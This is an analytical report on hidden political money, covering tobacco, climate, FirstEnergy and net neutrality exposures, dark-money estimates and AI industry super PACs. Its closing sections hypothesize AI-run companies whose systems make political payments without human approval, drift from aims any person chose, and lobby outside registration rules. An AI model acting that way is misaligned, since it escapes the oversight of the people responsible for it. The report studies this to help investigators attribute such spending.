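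Federal lobbying law already offers a narrower model, which requires B to name members that both help pay for its lobbying and help direct it. If the same test applied to election spending, B would have to name A in the second row, but not members who only pay dues. In the third row, A's ordinary dues would have to count as a contribution to the campaign. Otherwise, A could avoid disclosure by making sure that B paid with somebody else's money.

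## How concealed funding has come to light

Outsiders sometimes identify an organization's funders even where the law lets it keep them private. Tobacco companies, foundations that support opponents of climate policy, an Ohio electricity company and the broadband industry all paid for influence through other organizations. In each case the public eventually learned who at least some of the funders were, though usually after the decision the money was meant to affect.

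### Tobacco companies and their allies

In January 1954, American tobacco companies announced in newspaper advertisements that they would pay for independent research into smoking and health. They openly funded the new research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, but hid how much control their lawyers had over it. The lawyers picked some of its projects for their value in defending lawsuits.

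Tobacco companies also hid their funding of other groups. In 1993 Philip Morris hired the public relations firm APCO to create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which presented itself as a broad alliance against the misuse of science in regulation. Philip Morris wanted to discredit the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. The coalition also campaigned on other subjects, which made its link to tobacco harder to notice.

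The first strong evidence against the research council came from a lawsuit by a New Jersey smoker, Rose Cipollone. In 1988 the federal judge in her case wrote that a jury could find that the industry had conspired to mislead the public about the dangers of smoking. In 1994 a paralegal, Merrell Williams, leaked about 4,000 pages he had copied while working for a law firm that represented the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. The University of California, San Francisco, put many of them online the next year.

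The leak mainly covered one company. Minnesota and a health insurer sued the whole industry in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers, and the court ordered the companies to hand over about 35 million pages. A settlement in May 1998 opened the documents to the public. That November, a settlement with 46 other states required the companies to post their documents online and to close the research council and the Tobacco Institute, their trade association.

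The documents exposed Philip Morris's role in the Sound Science Coalition five years after the group formed, but the public had waited 44 years for a full account of the research council. Other findings came later because someone had to search the archive for them. In 2013, Amanda Fallin, Rachel Grana and Stanton Glantz reported that tobacco companies, mainly Philip Morris, had given at least $5.3 million between 1991 and 2002 to Citizens for a Sound Economy, an advocacy group that split into Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks in 2004.

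The documents reveal more than any tax return could, because they include plans and budgets that show both how much the companies paid the groups and what they wanted from them. Companies often settle lawsuits on condition that their documents stay confidential, but Minnesota insisted on settlement terms that made these public.

### Foundation money and climate policy

In April 1998 the New York Times reported on a leaked plan for a campaign to persuade Americans that climate science was uncertain. The team that drafted it included Steven Milloy, who by then ran the Sound Science Coalition, and people from Exxon, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. The plan listed several nonprofits that could handle the money. It was good evidence of what the team intended, but not of who later paid whom.

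In a 2014 study, Robert Brulle, a sociologist at Drexel University, tried to use public records to trace the funding of groups opposing action on climate change. He listed 118 organizations that he considered important in that opposition. According to Drexel's *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, he then combined their IRS filings with grant data from the Foundation Center, which collects information on foundations. He could analyze 91 of the organizations, and found that 140 foundations had made them 5,299 grants worth $558 million from 2003 to 2010.

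The grants Brulle found came to about $70 million a year. That was only about 8 percent of the organizations' combined income, which averaged just above $900 million a year, according to Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate*.

Even some of those grants could not be traced to a donor. The share that came through DonorsTrust and an affiliated fund rose from about 3 percent in 2003 to more than 20 percent in 2010. Over roughly the same period, visible grants from ExxonMobil's foundation and from foundations tied to the Koch family fell. These donors may have started giving anonymously, or they may have lost interest while new donors chose DonorsTrust. The timing is consistent with both explanations.

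Critics objected that Brulle had counted each group's whole budget. His list included the American Enterprise Institute, the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, which also work on issues like taxes and health care. If a foundation gave $1 million to a think tank that spent 5 percent of its budget on climate, Brulle would count the full $1 million, although a proportional share would be $50,000. The objection is right about the amounts, and it discredits news reports that described the $900 million as yearly spending against climate action. It weakens Brulle's main result much less, because that result is a map of which foundations supported which groups.

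The study also left out a lot of money, because foundation data do not include what individuals and companies gave directly to the 91 organizations. The $558 million could therefore understate what outside donors gave, though it could also overstate spending on climate.

Brulle and several coauthors returned to the foundations in *Obstructing action* (2021). He also reported in 2020, with Melissa Aronczyk and Jason Carmichael, that five major oil companies had spent about $3.6 billion on corporate advertising from 1986 to 2015. In 2022 he and Christian Downie used tax returns to examine trade associations active on climate issues. These associations spent about $3.4 billion on political activities from 2008 to 2018, including $2.2 billion on advertising and promotion. Both totals include spending on subjects other than climate.

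### FirstEnergy and Ohio's House Bill 6

FirstEnergy, an electricity company based in Akron, wanted Ohio to rescue two struggling nuclear plants that belonged to a subsidiary. It found an ally in Larry Householder, a Republican state representative who wanted to become speaker of the Ohio House. The money moved in four stages:

1. From March 2017, FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million to Generation Now, a 501(c)(4) group that Householder secretly controlled. Some of it passed first through Partners for Progress, another 501(c)(4) group that FirstEnergy funded.
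2. In 2018, Generation Now paid for advertising and gave money to a political action committee to help elect candidates who would back Householder for speaker.
3. Householder became speaker in January 2019, and the legislature passed House Bill 6 that July, with about $1 billion for the plants.
4. Generation Now then paid for a campaign to stop opponents from putting a repeal of the law on the ballot. Householder also used some of the money for his own debts and a house in Florida.

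Generation Now played the same role as C in the main example, so the political action committee's reports listed it but not FirstEnergy. By spring 2019, as Generation Now advertised for the bill, reporters and opponents suspected that FirstEnergy was paying but could not prove it from public filings.

Investigators built the case from recorded conversations and bank records. Tyler Fehrman, who worked on the repeal campaign, went to the FBI after the lobbyist Matt Borges offered him money for inside information, and he recorded their later conversations. Undercover agents recorded another lobbyist, Neil Clark, explaining that nobody would know that money given to the group went to the speaker, Larry Householder. Investigators then used bank records to trace the payments. Federal agents arrested Householder and four associates in July 2020, a little over three years after the first payment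 and one year after the bill passed.

Generation Now pleaded guilty in 2021. FirstEnergy admitted its role that July and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. A jury convicted Householder in 2023, and he is serving a 20-year sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court left his conviction in place on April 27, 2026, as Wen (2026) wrote for the Ohio Democratic Party.

In 2019, FirstEnergy paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before he became Ohio's top utility regulator. State prosecutors allege that the company's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and former chief lobbyist, Michael Dowling, arranged the payment in return for favors. In March 2026, jurors deadlocked after nine days of deliberation, partly over whether Randazzo counted as a public official when the company paid him. A grand jury indicted both men again in June, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives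 reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). They were also asking the judge to acquit them in the first case.

Investigators could demand the bank records because they suspected bribery. If FirstEnergy had given Generation Now the same $60 million without any deal with Householder, the gifts would probably have been lawful, and the public might still not know who made them.

### The net neutrality comments

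In spring 2017 the FCC asked the public to comment on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. In May, people whose names appeared on identical comments against the rules told reporters from The Verge that they had not written them, according to Fortune (2017). ZDNet found 128,000 copies of one message.

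New York's attorney general began investigating that spring and asked the FCC for evidence that only the commission held. He wrote in a public letter, quoted by Gizmodo, that his office had received no substantive response after six months. That November the data scientist Jeff Kao found that 1.3 million comments were variations on one template, with words swapped to make them look original. The FCC repealed the rules on December 14, before anyone had established who was behind the comments.

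Reporters solved part of the puzzle without any power to demand records. The method appears in BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, published in 2019:

1. The FCC had let campaigns upload comments in bulk. The reporters obtained the upload records, which identified many of the people who had submitted them.
2. They checked samples of the commenters' email addresses against a website that lists addresses exposed in data breaches.
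3. In a set of 1.9 million comments, 94 percent of the addresses came from one breach. No other major uploader's comments overlapped with that breach by more than 50 percent.
4. They found that almost all the remaining 6 percent reused names from a 2016 campaign about cable boxes. Of roughly 100,000 people recorded as commenting in that campaign, 99.9 percent appeared again.

Shane Cory, founder of the political consultancy Media Bridge, had uploaded the whole set of comments. Media Bridge responded that a high match rate was a sign that the commenters were real people, since most Americans' details have leaked somewhere. That could explain some overlap with breaches in general, but not why Media Bridge's list matched one particular breach much more closely than anyone else's did. In a check of 100 comments, the details also matched the stolen records, even in a street address that had underscores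 in place of spaces.

The reporters traced the work back through several contractors. LCX Digital, an advertising firm, had supplied the names to Media Bridge, which was working for the political strategist Ralph Reed. Reed worked for Broadband for America, an industry group that represented companies including AT&T, Comcast and Cox. Reed's lawyer said Reed's firm had told its vendors to verify people's identities and had received assurances that they did.

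The attorney general's office had the power to obtain the contractors' and the industry's own records. BuzzFeed News' *14 Groups Have Been Subpoenaed Over The Millions Of Anti-Net Neutrality Comments* reported that in October 2018 the office subpoenaed 14 organizations, including Broadband for America and several groups on the other side of the debate. In May 2021, four years after the first suspicions, the office announced that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, about 50 cents for each one, according to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021).

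Most of the rest, more than 7.7 million comments in favor of the rules, came from a 19-year-old in California. The office could not identify who was behind another 1.6 million.

The subpoenas also produced evidence of motive, which the upload records could not provide. According to internal documents, the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. In an email that Law & Crime quoted from the attorney general's report, one industry executive wrote that Pai should be able to talk about the large number of comments on his side.

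But the office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had directly known about the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. Instead, three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021. Insurance Journal's *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC* (2023) reported that LCX and two others agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023. A long chain of contractors can therefore protect a funder even after investigators trace all of it, because each extra contractor makes it harder to prove what the funder knew.

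The report did not name the broadband companies involved, so the public still cannot tell how much each one paid. Similarly, the insurers' money that went to the Chamber of Commerce could be traced back only to their trade association.

### How long each exposure took

The delays in this table run from the first substantial public suspicion to the main proof.

| Case | First suspicion | Main proof | Delay | What worked | What stayed hidden |
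|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1988, a smoker's lawsuit | 1998, release of company documents | 10 years | A leak, then court orders | Whatever the companies did not write down or keep |
| Climate | 1998, a leaked plan | 2014, Brulle's study | 16 years | Matched filings | Most of the groups' donors |
| House Bill 6 | 2019, advertising for the bill | 2020, federal charges | About 1 year | Informants, recordings and bank records | Little about the main payments |
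| Net neutrality | 2017, denials by supposed commenters | 2021, attorney general's report | 4 years | Subpoenas, after reporters matched data | Each company's share |

These four cases are well documented because somebody traced the money, so they don't show that hidden funders usually come to light within a decade or so. If ten concealed campaigns began in 2017 and investigators exposed two of them by 2021, the average delay for those two would be at most four years, however long the other eight stayed secret.

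The cases are also unusual in what the funders or their contractors did. In three of them, investigators obtained private records because they were pursuing bribery, identity theft or the health costs of smoking, rather than secrecy. Brulle had no such access, and most of the money he studied remains untraced. A company that pays its dues, breaks no law and leaves the details to its trade association gives nobody grounds for a subpoena. Such companies may be far more common than companies like FirstEnergy, but we cannot estimate their number from cases that ended in exposure.

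## Estimating how much political money stays hidden

Analysts estimate how much political money stays hidden by adding up the election money passing through groups that do not name their donors. Their totals depend on which records they search and which groups they include.

### What the $1.9 billion for 2024 contains

Massoglia built the Brennan Center's total for the 2024 federal elections from four kinds of spending by nonprofits and shell companies.

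| Spending | Amount | Share of total | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to super PACs | $1.3 billion | 68% | Super PACs' reports to the FEC |
| Online ads | $315 million | 17% | Platforms' ad libraries |
| Television ads | About $242 million | 13% | Commercial ad tracking |
| Direct spending reported to the FEC | About $43 million | 2% | The groups' own reports |

The last row is the easiest to look up, because the groups report this spending in their own names, but it holds less than 2.5 percent of the total. This kind of spending peaked at about $309 million in 2012. The Brennan Center's *Dark Money from Shadow Parties Is Booming in Congressional Elections* (2024) attributes the drop since then to the shift toward funding super PACs and toward ads timed to avoid reporting, so the drop doesn't mean that hidden money has nearly disappeared. In the main example, C's $500,000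 gift to D belongs in the first row, and C has nothing in the last.

Adding up every payment in a chain would count the same money several times. A's dues, B's grant and C's gift total $2.1 million, but only $500,000 reached D, the super PAC. Massoglia's method counts only C's gift to D.

For ads that the groups bought themselves, she added each group's television and online spending, compared the sum with what the group had reported to the FEC, and used the larger amount. Suppose C spends $3 million on television and online ads and reports $1 million to the FEC. She would count $3 million, assuming that the $1 million paid for some of the same ads. If the $1 million paid for mail instead, C spent $4 million and the total is $1 million too low.

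Super PACs funded by nonprofits create another risk of double counting. The Wesleyan Media Project (2025), which tracks political advertising, found that groups with undisclosed donors spent $276.7 million on television ads in the 2024 cycle. That figure includes super PACs funded only by such groups, including Last Best Place PAC, whose main donor was Majority Forward, a nonprofit tied to Senate Democrats. Majority Forward's gift already belongs in the first row of the table, so adding the super PAC's ads would count that money twice. Without these super PACs, the project's figure is about $242 million, which matches Massoglia's.

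The groups never reported most of that $242 million to the FEC. One Nation, a nonprofit tied to Senate Republicans, ran 3,700 television spots in Wisconsin's Senate race between the day after the August primary and September 3, shortly before the reporting window opened. The spots cost nearly $4 million, and One Nation did not have to report any of it.

The $1.9 billion also leaves out ads on streaming services and local cable, unreported radio ads, most mail and billboards, and payments to influencers. Massoglia therefore calls it a conservative estimate. But the online part could be too high, because Facebook and Instagram account for $238 million of it and their ad library includes ads about national issues, some of which may have had little to do with an election. Without any online ads, the total would still be about $1.6 billion.

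### Why the 2026 totals look smaller

Waldman (2026) noted in *$1 billion in Secret Cash Is Reshaping the Midterms* that The New York Times had counted $1 billion in dark money for the 2026 midterms by late August. Legum, writing in the newsletter Popular Information, later counted $1.4 billion using reports that committees filed about two weeks before the election.

Legum's figure covers fewer categories than the $1.9 billion. It includes nonprofits' gifts to super PACs and the spending they must report to the FEC. It excludes online ads and mail that don't expressly ask for a vote, as well as television and radio ads that don't ask for one and ran more than 60 days before the general election. Such ads made up most of the $557 million in the television and online rows for 2024. Legum's count also stops in mid-October and covers only nonprofits, while Massoglia's includes shell companies.

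The 2024 and 2026 totals cover different categories, so the $500 million drop between them does not mean that hidden money fell. The closest match in the 2024 data is gifts to super PACs plus direct spending, which came to about $1.34 billion for the whole cycle. The 2026 figure had already passed that almost three weeks before the election. This suggests that 2026 set a record in these categories, although the two analysts may have classified some groups differently. Legum's own comparison is more reliable because it uses the same method and the same point in each cycle. It shows that hidden money in 2026 was more than six times as high as in 2018.

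The amounts transferred to super PACs are much less uncertain than the amounts spent on ads. Shaw listed gifts totaling $197.7 million to the main congressional super PACs from four nonprofits tied to party leaders. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) reached the same figure.

### The dispute over what counts as dark money

The Institute for Free Speech argues that the term "dark money" exaggerates a small problem. In *Five Misconceptions About "Dark Money"*, Nese (2015) found that nonprofits spent $309 million in 2012 without itemizing their donors, just under 4.3 percent of the $7.3 billion spent on all federal races. A later brief from the institute, summarized on the Election Law Blog, put the share at 2.9 percent for 2015 and 2016. In the Election Law Blog's *In the Dark About 'Dark Money'*, Bradley Smith, the institute's founder,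 calls the term a pejorative with a "malleable" definition.

These percentages cover only nonprofits' direct spending, which is now a very small part of the hidden money. Counting only direct spending would make the 2024 total $43 million instead of $1.9 billion. Legum's $1.4 billion is about 10 percent of the $13.4 billion he counted in all midterm spending, although super PACs may not have spent every gift by then. A New York Times analysis that Shaw cites found that groups with undisclosed donors supplied nearly one in five dollars given to super PACs in 2024, up from about one in 100 in 2012.

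A national percentage also understates how much of this money voters in close races encounter. Campaign Legal Center's *Dark Money Matters* reports that groups with secret donors accounted for 10 to 20 percent of outside spending in each of the five most expensive Senate races of 2016. Petry's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2026) found that such groups had supplied 36 percent of the $49.4 million raised by super PACs supporting three of the leading candidates in the 2026 Texas Senate race.

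Smith's complaint about the definition is stronger than the argument about size. AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, does not name its donors, but a voter who learns that it gave $30 million to a super PAC can guess what the money is for. A voter would learn almost nothing from the name Condorcet Initiative Corp., one of three Virginia nonprofits that formed within two months of one another, share a treasurer and gave a combined $11.2 million to ten super PACs. Shaw counts both kinds of gift the same way.

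Denes, Scanlon and Schulz (2022) use a broader definition in *Disclosure in Democracy*, counting $2.1 billion in independent expenditures from 2008 to 2018 by political organizations linked to nonprofits. They included spending by super PACs with nonprofit affiliates, even if some of the money came from donors the super PACs had named.

The usual totals also leave out money hidden only until after the vote. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that super PACs appearing shortly before an election are not always dark money. If Our Heritage Matters, the super PAC that registered in mid-October, names individuals as its donors, its $8 million will count as disclosed.

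### How much comes from companies

None of these totals separates companies' money from that of wealthy individuals. Researchers have tried to estimate the corporate share from companies' voluntary reports, leaked donor lists and records released by courts.

The Center for Public Integrity (2014) searched the websites and reports of the 300 largest public companies in the United States, mostly for 2012. About a third reported payments to politically active nonprofits. These payments totaled $173 million, 83 percent of which went to trade associations. The center first published a total of $185 million, but the electricity company Exelon then said its disclosures had counted about $13 million twice.

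Multiplying $173 million by three would not give a reliable estimate for all 300 companies, because those that disclose may give more or less than those that do not. Walmart, ExxonMobil and AT&T were among the companies that reported nothing. The published reports were often incomplete. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce took in $188 million that year, but the center could trace only about $11 million to 62 named companies.

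Denes and colleagues collected similar reports from companies in the S&P 500. Of the 681 companies in the index at some point between 2010 and 2017, 129 reported giving to dark money groups. The reported total grew about 3.5-fold, from $40 million to $142 million, but the number of companies reporting such gifts grew about fivefold, so the average per reporting company fell by roughly 30 percent. Much of the apparent growth may therefore reflect better disclosure.

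Leaked donor lists include companies that did not choose to disclose. In *Going Dark*, Guedhami, Knill and colleagues (2025) studied three groups whose donors became public in 2011, 2014 and 2019, and identified 237 corporate donors. The first list came from a whistleblower, the second from a document posted online by mistake, and the third from litigation.

These lists are also a poor basis for a national estimate. Only two of them include amounts. For the third group, Americans for Job Security, the researchers linked seven of the 16 companies to the group through a gift from a board member, so some of the money may have been personal. All three groups supported conservative or pro-business causes, and companies that give to other groups may behave differently.

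Investors' reactions suggest that even these three groups differed. *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity* (Werner, 2017) found that share prices rose on average for companies exposed as donors to a Republican governors' group. *Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity* (Minefee, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) applied the same method to donors to the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings companies and state lawmakers together to draft bills, and found that their share prices fell.

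India has a much fuller record of a hidden channel. In 2018 it began letting companies buy "electoral bonds", vouchers that they could deposit in a political party's bank account without public disclosure. The Indian Supreme Court struck down the scheme in February 2024 and ordered the release of the buyers' names. Puri and Vallée (2026), in *Corporate Dark Money in Politics*, found that parties had raised almost $2 billion through the bonds in six years, compared with about $1.2 billion in disclosed corporate donations over 20 years. The record is still incomplete, because the released names only cover purchases from April 2019 onward.

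About 800 companies gave through bonds, the hidden channel, but only about 150 of them also gave publicly. The average hidden donor was also more than four times as large as the average disclosed donor by book value of equity. An estimate based on companies that gave openly would therefore have missed most of the hidden donors and misjudged their size. India's ratio of hidden to disclosed money does not apply to the United States, where the rules on corporate giving are different.

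### What the data can bound

Spending that never enters a public record is the hardest to estimate. Petry reports that more than a quarter of digital content creators said someone had approached them about promoting political content during the 2024 election. That shows the practice was common, but not how much it cost. Political operatives also buy established social media accounts, erase their history and use them under new names, so there is no ad for an ad library to record.

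Tax returns can at least give an upper limit on what a particular nonprofit spent on politics. Denes and colleagues found that the revenues of the groups they studied rose from about $2 billion in 2008 to nearly $4 billion in 2018, far more than the political spending visible in FEC data, which they call the tip of the iceberg. The difference doesn't measure hidden political spending, however, because the groups also do nonpolitical work and about half their revenue came from sources other than contributions and grants. Grants from one group to another are also counted twice as revenue. LaPira's estimate of unreported lobbying can't supply the missing figure either, because it covers a different activity.

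The data are much better for recorded spending whose donors are unknown. Through late August 2026, Shaw identified $642 million in gifts from nonprofits with undisclosed donors, or 14 percent of the $4.6 billion in large itemized contributions he examined. He left out about $75 million from organizations whose nonprofit status he could not confirm and about $140 million from LLCs and investment vehicles. Including both amounts would raise the total to $857 million, or about 19 percent. The hidden share of these contributions was therefore between 14 and 19 percent, or higher if any of the remaining donors were straw donors giving other people's money.

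A donor can also be publicly named without the public knowing who controls it. The $140 million in Shaw's data is an upper limit on the amount given by companies like F Holdings, because it includes money from some companies with well-known owners.

Identifying a trade association as a donor does not establish who controlled the gift. Issue One's *Donors, key findings, and profiles of the top 15 dark money groups* identified 23 donors to one large group, but together they had supplied only 13 percent of its funding. The largest listed gift was $12 million from the drug industry's trade association, and the listing does not show which drug companies, if any, wanted the association to give it.

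## How far outsiders could attribute spending by AI-run organizations

An AI-run organization is a company or other body in which AI systems make most operating decisions, including how to spend money. If one spent money on politics, the money would pass through the same banks, nonprofits and super PACs as anyone else's. People still run the political groups that AI companies and their investors fund, but those groups show how much outsiders can learn today about who is behind political spending.

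### What is known about the AI industry's political groups

AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to industry super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the activity came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks spent $21.3 million on one candidate in a New York primary, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

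| Group | What the public knows | Why it is public |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (super PAC) | $75.1 million raised, almost all from Marc Andreessen, Benjamin Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | It must report its donors to the FEC |
| Build American AI (501(c)(4)) | $5 million from Leading the Future | Leading the Future reported the gift |
| Public First Action (501(c)(4)) | $40 million from Anthropic | Anthropic announced both of its gifts |
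| Public First Action (501(c)(4)) | $24.3 million given to three super PACs | The super PACs reported it |

The super PACs are the easiest to trace. For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), the investigative outlet Bellingcat examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI, but FEC filings showed that Leading the Future had funded the sponsors of both.

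The network's total is harder to establish. Koltai puts it at $125 million and cites FEC filings, but Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million and had just over $20 million left after the election. Those amounts fit the $75.1 million in receipts listed by Citation Needed's online tracker, *Leading the Future*. The $125 million matches a total the network had announced for its super PACs and nonprofits together, as NOTUS reported in early 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that the announced total had passed $140 million by April.

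The tracker shows $80.8 million in outside money across the network's super PACs, at least $59 million less than the network says it raised. Some of the difference may be pledges that donors have not yet paid, and some may be in the nonprofit Build American AI. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that the nonprofit says it has $50 million for campaigns supporting data centers. Leading the Future paid out $52 million, of which $40 million went to its two main super PACs, so it could have given Build American AI at most $12 million. If the nonprofit has $50 million, at least $38 million came from sources it has not had to name.

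Anthropic, Public First Action's best-known donor, probably did not pay for the group's election work. Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its $20 million gifts may be used to influence an election. If the group kept to that restriction, the $24.3 million it gave to super PACs came from other donors. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million. That would leave more than $60 million from other donors. Anthropic's gifts could still have helped indirectly by freeing those donors' money for elections.

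The public learned of the restriction by chance. Several news outlets had assumed that Anthropic was paying for campaign ads, and the company corrected them only after a reporter asked whether its first gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections. That gift became public in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

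Outsiders may not be able to tell what a super PAC bought, even when its donors are named. Campaign Legal Center accuses Leading the Future's two main affiliates of hiding their suppliers behind shell companies, in a complaint to the FEC described in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). More than 90 percent of the affiliates' spending went to two corporations that registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The FEC cannot rule on the complaint until it has a quorum.

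### Repeating the trace with an AI-run company

Now suppose company A is AI-run. AI systems negotiate its contracts, set its prices and pay its bills, and a few human directors oversee them. A pays B $1 million, and the money reaches D's ads against the senator as before. What follows is inference, since people run all the groups described above. The percentages are invented to show how the steps combine.

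| Step | Chance of resolving it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| From the ad to D | 99% | 99% |
| From D to C | 95% | 94% |
| From C to B | 70% | 66% |
| From B to A | 10% | 6.6% |
| From A to whoever chose the spending | 10% | 0.66% |

The first three steps would be the same whoever ran A, and the fourth is hard because members' dues are private. An AI-run company mainly changes the last step.

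Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, but they are not, because one subpoena can open both B's and A's records. Suppose one case in ten leads to an official investigation, which has a 91 percent chance of resolving each of the last two steps. Without an investigation, the chance for each is 1 percent. Each step still has a 10 percent chance on average, but the chance of resolving both is 8.3 percent instead of 1 percent. The chance of completing the whole trace rises from 0.66 percent to about 5.5 percent.

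Almost all of those successes come from the investigated cases. In the other nine-tenths of cases, only about one trace in 15,000 would succeed. Investigators usually get private records because they suspect a crime, so lawful spending would mostly go uninvestigated.

### A company's name does not identify who decided

Even a perfect trace of the money ends at A, because the bank transfers would be the same under each of these explanations of what happened inside it.

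| What happened inside A | Record that would show it | Did a person choose the spending? |
|---|---|---|
| An executive told the system to fund a campaign against the senator | The instruction | Yes |
| The system proposed the payment, and a director studied and approved it | The proposal and the approval | Yes, though the idea was the system's |
| The system put the payment in a batch of 400, and a director approved the batch within a minute | The approval log, with times | Only formally |
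| The system chose the payment and made it without asking anyone | The system's logs and the rules on who may release payments | No |

An investigator could start with the rules on who may release payments, because A's bank should have a copy. If the system can release only $50,000 without a person's approval, somebody must have authorized the $1 million. If it can release any amount, the investigator needs the logs. The system's own written explanation of its choice would be useful evidence, but it might leave out what actually led to it.

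Foreign agents law depends on whether a principal gave an order or made a request, but in the last row there may be no such person.

It is reasonable to hold the directors responsible for the spending because they gave the system authority to spend, much as it would be if they had hired a lobbyist and left the strategy to her. But their responsibility doesn't tell voters whether anyone at A wanted the senator to lose. The directors' names may be enough for a regulator who wants somebody to fine, but a regulator would need the internal records to find out whether AI systems are gaining political influence of their own.

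### Why using intermediaries is weak evidence

Outsiders who cannot see those records might try to judge A by its pattern of payments. If an AI-run company pays through several nonprofits, they might suspect that its spending no longer serves aims that any person chose.

Suppose 10,000 AI-run organizations spend money on politics and 100 of them have drifted. All 100 use intermediaries, but so do 40 percent of the other 9,900, or 3,960 organizations. Knowing that an organization uses an intermediary therefore raises the probability that it has drifted from 1 percent to only about 2.5 percent (100 of 4,060), which is weak grounds for an accusation. The 40 percent is invented, but indirect payment is clearly common among people. Both AI industry networks use it, and so do many other donors to super PACs.

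A missing record of human approval would be much better evidence. Suppose 80 percent of the drifted organizations have no record of a person approving their political payments, compared with 2 percent of the others. Among organizations that use intermediaries, 80 drifted ones and about 79 others would lack a record, so the probability that an organization without one has drifted would rise to about 50 percent. That would justify an audit, though about half of the organizations audited would only have kept poor records.

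### Fewer witnesses, cheaper intermediaries and more records

Leaks and informants have exposed some hidden funders, and an AI-run company would have fewer people who could come forward. If 20 employees know about a payment and each has a 2 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 33 percent. With two employees, it is 4 percent. The calculation assumes employees decide independently and ignores people at B, C and D, who may also know. If AI systems ran those organizations too, the number of potential witnesses would fall much further.

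AI systems could also make intermediaries cheaper to run by doing their bookkeeping and preparing their filings. Each added organization makes a trace more likely to fail. If two more nonprofits stood between B and C, and investigators could get past each one 70 percent of the time, the chance of tracing the ad back to B would fall from 66 percent to 32 percent. But every new nonprofit needs a bank account and has a formation date, either of which could give investigators a lead. Ownership registers could help with shell companies if the public could search them.

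Better records are the main advantage for investigators. A human executive can ask B for a campaign over the phone and leave no record. An AI system usually receives its instructions as text, and A can log each message it sends and each payment it requests. A full log could show who asked for the campaign more clearly than witnesses' memories. But A would own the log and normally decide what to record and how long to keep it, so the log would help an investigator with a subpoena much more than it would help a journalist.

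### Lobbying law assumes a human lobbyist

Campaign finance law treats a company as a person, so A would have the same duties as any other company if it gave money directly to D. Lobbying law is different because the duty to register depends on what individual people do.

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. John Nay, of Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, expects that AI will help human lobbyists at first, and that people will gradually oversee less of what it writes to Congress and regulators.

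Suppose A's system sends Senate staff 2,000 emails about an electricity bill over three months. The emails seem to count as lobbying contacts under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Activities*. But under the U.S. Code's *Registration of lobbyists*, A has to register only if it employs a lobbyist, and only an "individual" can be a lobbyist, according to the House's *Lobbyist*.

A court might treat the employee who supervises the system as the sender of its emails. She would then easily meet the requirement of more than one contact. But if she spent five of her 500 working hours in those three months on this work, lobbying would take up 1 percent of her time, far below the 20 percent threshold. A would then not have to register, no matter how many emails the system sent.

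If A employs even one person who qualifies as a lobbyist, it must report its lobbying. But the reports would name only the human lobbyist, and readers might reasonably assume that she had made the contacts.

### Who is behind a flood of public comments

Automation can disconnect public comments from the people they are supposed to represent. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to shift buyers from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. Public records showed that the emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times article reprinted by Government Technology.

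Agency staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the messages. Even if those five were typical, a sample that small is consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent of the emails being unauthorized. Other evidence adds to the suspicion. Several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one email thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that his own staff had written.

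It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, though he confirms that the company offers it. The emails may not have decided the vote, because about 250 people joined the meeting and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court.

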